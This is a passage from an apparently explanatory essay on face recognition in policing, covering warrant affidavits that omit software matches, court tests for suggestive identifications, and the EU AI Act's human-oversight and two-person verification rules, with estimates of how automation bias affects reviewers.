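Virginia's rule could unintentionally mislead judges. If an officer leaves the match out of the affidavit, the judge may see only that a witness picked the suspect from six photos. A judge who does not know that software selected the suspect is likely to overestimate the value of that identification. The law seems to let officers mention the search as background, but the quoted rule does not require them to.

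Officers in other states have withheld such information without any rule telling them to. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the affidavit against Randal Quran Reid in Louisiana attributed his identification to "a credible source", which was Clearview AI's software. A detective in Baton Rouge then relied on that identification to get a second warrant against Reid, for a different theft. The sheriff's office had also obtained warrants against two other people for the first theft, which the same judge had signed on the word of "a credible source". The sheriff's office later settled Reid's lawsuit for $200,000.

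A defendant can challenge a warrant under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision on false statements in warrant applications. Courts also apply it to misleading omissions, asking whether the application would still have shown probable cause if it had included the missing facts. But the defendant has to know about the omission first, and can't learn of it from an affidavit that cites only a credible source.

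In an Ohio murder case, Cleveland police used Clearview to help identify Qeyeon Tolbert as a suspect and obtained a warrant to search his home. NACDL's *State v. Tolbert* argues that the detective presented the result as a positive identification and concealed that it came from face recognition. The trial judge threw out the evidence from the search. He compared the match to an anonymous informant's tip, which is not enough for probable cause by itself, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*.

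Police can corroborate a tip by checking details that a stranger could not have guessed. A face recognition match contains no such details, only the claim that two faces look alike, so an officer who looks at the same two pictures and agrees has not corroborated the match in that sense.

Prosecutors responded that the match was only one part of a larger investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. If the other evidence was strong enough on its own, adding the missing facts about the search would not have changed the outcome. An appeals court then ordered the trial judge to reconsider because he had not properly stated his reasons, Bloomberg Law's *Scrutinize facial recognition tech in warrant, Ohio court orders* reports. The order did not decide how much police must tell a judge about a search.

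In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court held that the defence was entitled to material it needed to test the reliability of face recognition technology. Police investigating a robbery had sent surveillance video to New York City's police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. His lawyers asked for information about the software and its error rates, changes to the probe image, the other candidates, and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge had refused their request.

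The candidate list can be especially valuable because it could show that the software ranked other men higher, or that several candidates looked as much like the robber as the defendant did. But a defendant usually gets such material only after the police have arrested and charged him, so it can prevent a wrongful conviction but not the arrest.

### How courts judge a suggestive identification

A defendant can also ask a court to exclude the witness's identification from the trial. The main American test comes from the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Manson v. Brathwaite*. An undercover officer had bought heroin from a man in a doorway and later identified the seller from a single photo that a colleague gave him. The Court considered this procedure suggestive but found the identification reliable and therefore allowed it.

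Under the test, a judge first asks whether the police used an unnecessarily suggestive procedure. If they did, the judge weighs its influence against signs that the identification is reliable:

- how well the witness could see the culprit
- how closely the witness was paying attention
- how accurate the witness's earlier description was
- how certain the witness was
- how much time had passed since the crime

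The test can deal with a witness who heard about the match, because a judge who learns that a detective told the witness "the software found him" could easily consider that suggestive. If the witness had watched only a video, like the contractor in the Williams case, the first two signs of reliability would also count against the identification.

The test for suggestiveness works less well for an innocent lookalike. If the array contains five fillers who fit the description, and an officer who does not know which photo shows the suspect gives the usual warning, a judge would probably find nothing suggestive and end the inquiry there. The judge could not tell from the six photos that the software's candidate stands out.

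A defence lawyer could argue that the police made the array suggestive by building it around the search result. A prosecutor could answer that the police always have some reason for choosing a suspect, and that the fillers were fair. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), the Supreme Court limited the test to suggestive circumstances that the police arranged. Neither case involved a suspect found by software.

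Even if the judge goes on to assess reliability, the listed signs may do little to show whether the witness picked a lookalike. A description of the culprit will usually fit a man who resembles him, and the witness may be sincerely certain, like the restaurant manager who picked Dillon. A good view of the culprit is more useful because it may help the witness notice small differences.

Unless the police disclose the search, the defence will see only an ordinary array and have no reason to raise any of this. With disclosure, the defence could show the probe image and the six photos to people who know nothing about the case and ask them which man looks most like the person in the probe image. If nearly all of them chose the defendant, the judge would have evidence that he stood out for a reason other than guilt. This would not prove his innocence, since a guilty man would stand out too.

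### Two reviewers under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include software that identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. The people who oversee such a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. It does not require anyone to hide the similarity score, and telling people to ignore the software's answer does not reliably work.

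Under a second rule in the same article, nobody may act on an identification from such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A shop in the EU that was otherwise allowed to use the technology would therefore need two trained people to confirm an alert before staff approached a customer.

The Act allows an exception to the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only if EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. The duty concerning automation bias still applies, but the two-person rule may not apply to police, who can do the most harm by acting on a false match. Another article forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a search of recorded images. Like the American "lead only" rule, it does not specify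 what else they need.

None of these duties applies to face recognition yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The word "separately" suggests that each person must make their own judgement, but Article 14 does not forbid showing both of them the software's score. According to the Act's introductory notes, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Two employees could therefore each confirm a match by pressing a button after seeing the same alert and score.

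Two such people are not independent of the software, even if they never speak to each other. The Maryland face-matching experiment gives a rough idea of the effect. Without a label, people accepted 19 percent of different-person pairs, so two people whose mistakes were independent would both accept just under 4 percent. With a "same" label, people accepted 25 percent, and both would accept about 6 percent. Two confirmations would then raise a 20 percent chance of a correct match to 67 percent, compared with 77 percent if neither had seen the label. At the rates in the second Kent experiment, both people would accept 27 percent of false matches after a wrong label and 10 percent without one.

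These figures still overstate how well the two-person rule works, because some lookalikes fool nearly everyone. An organisation could comply with Article 14 and avoid part of the problem by hiding the score from both people until they have answered and using the blind second review described in the previous section.
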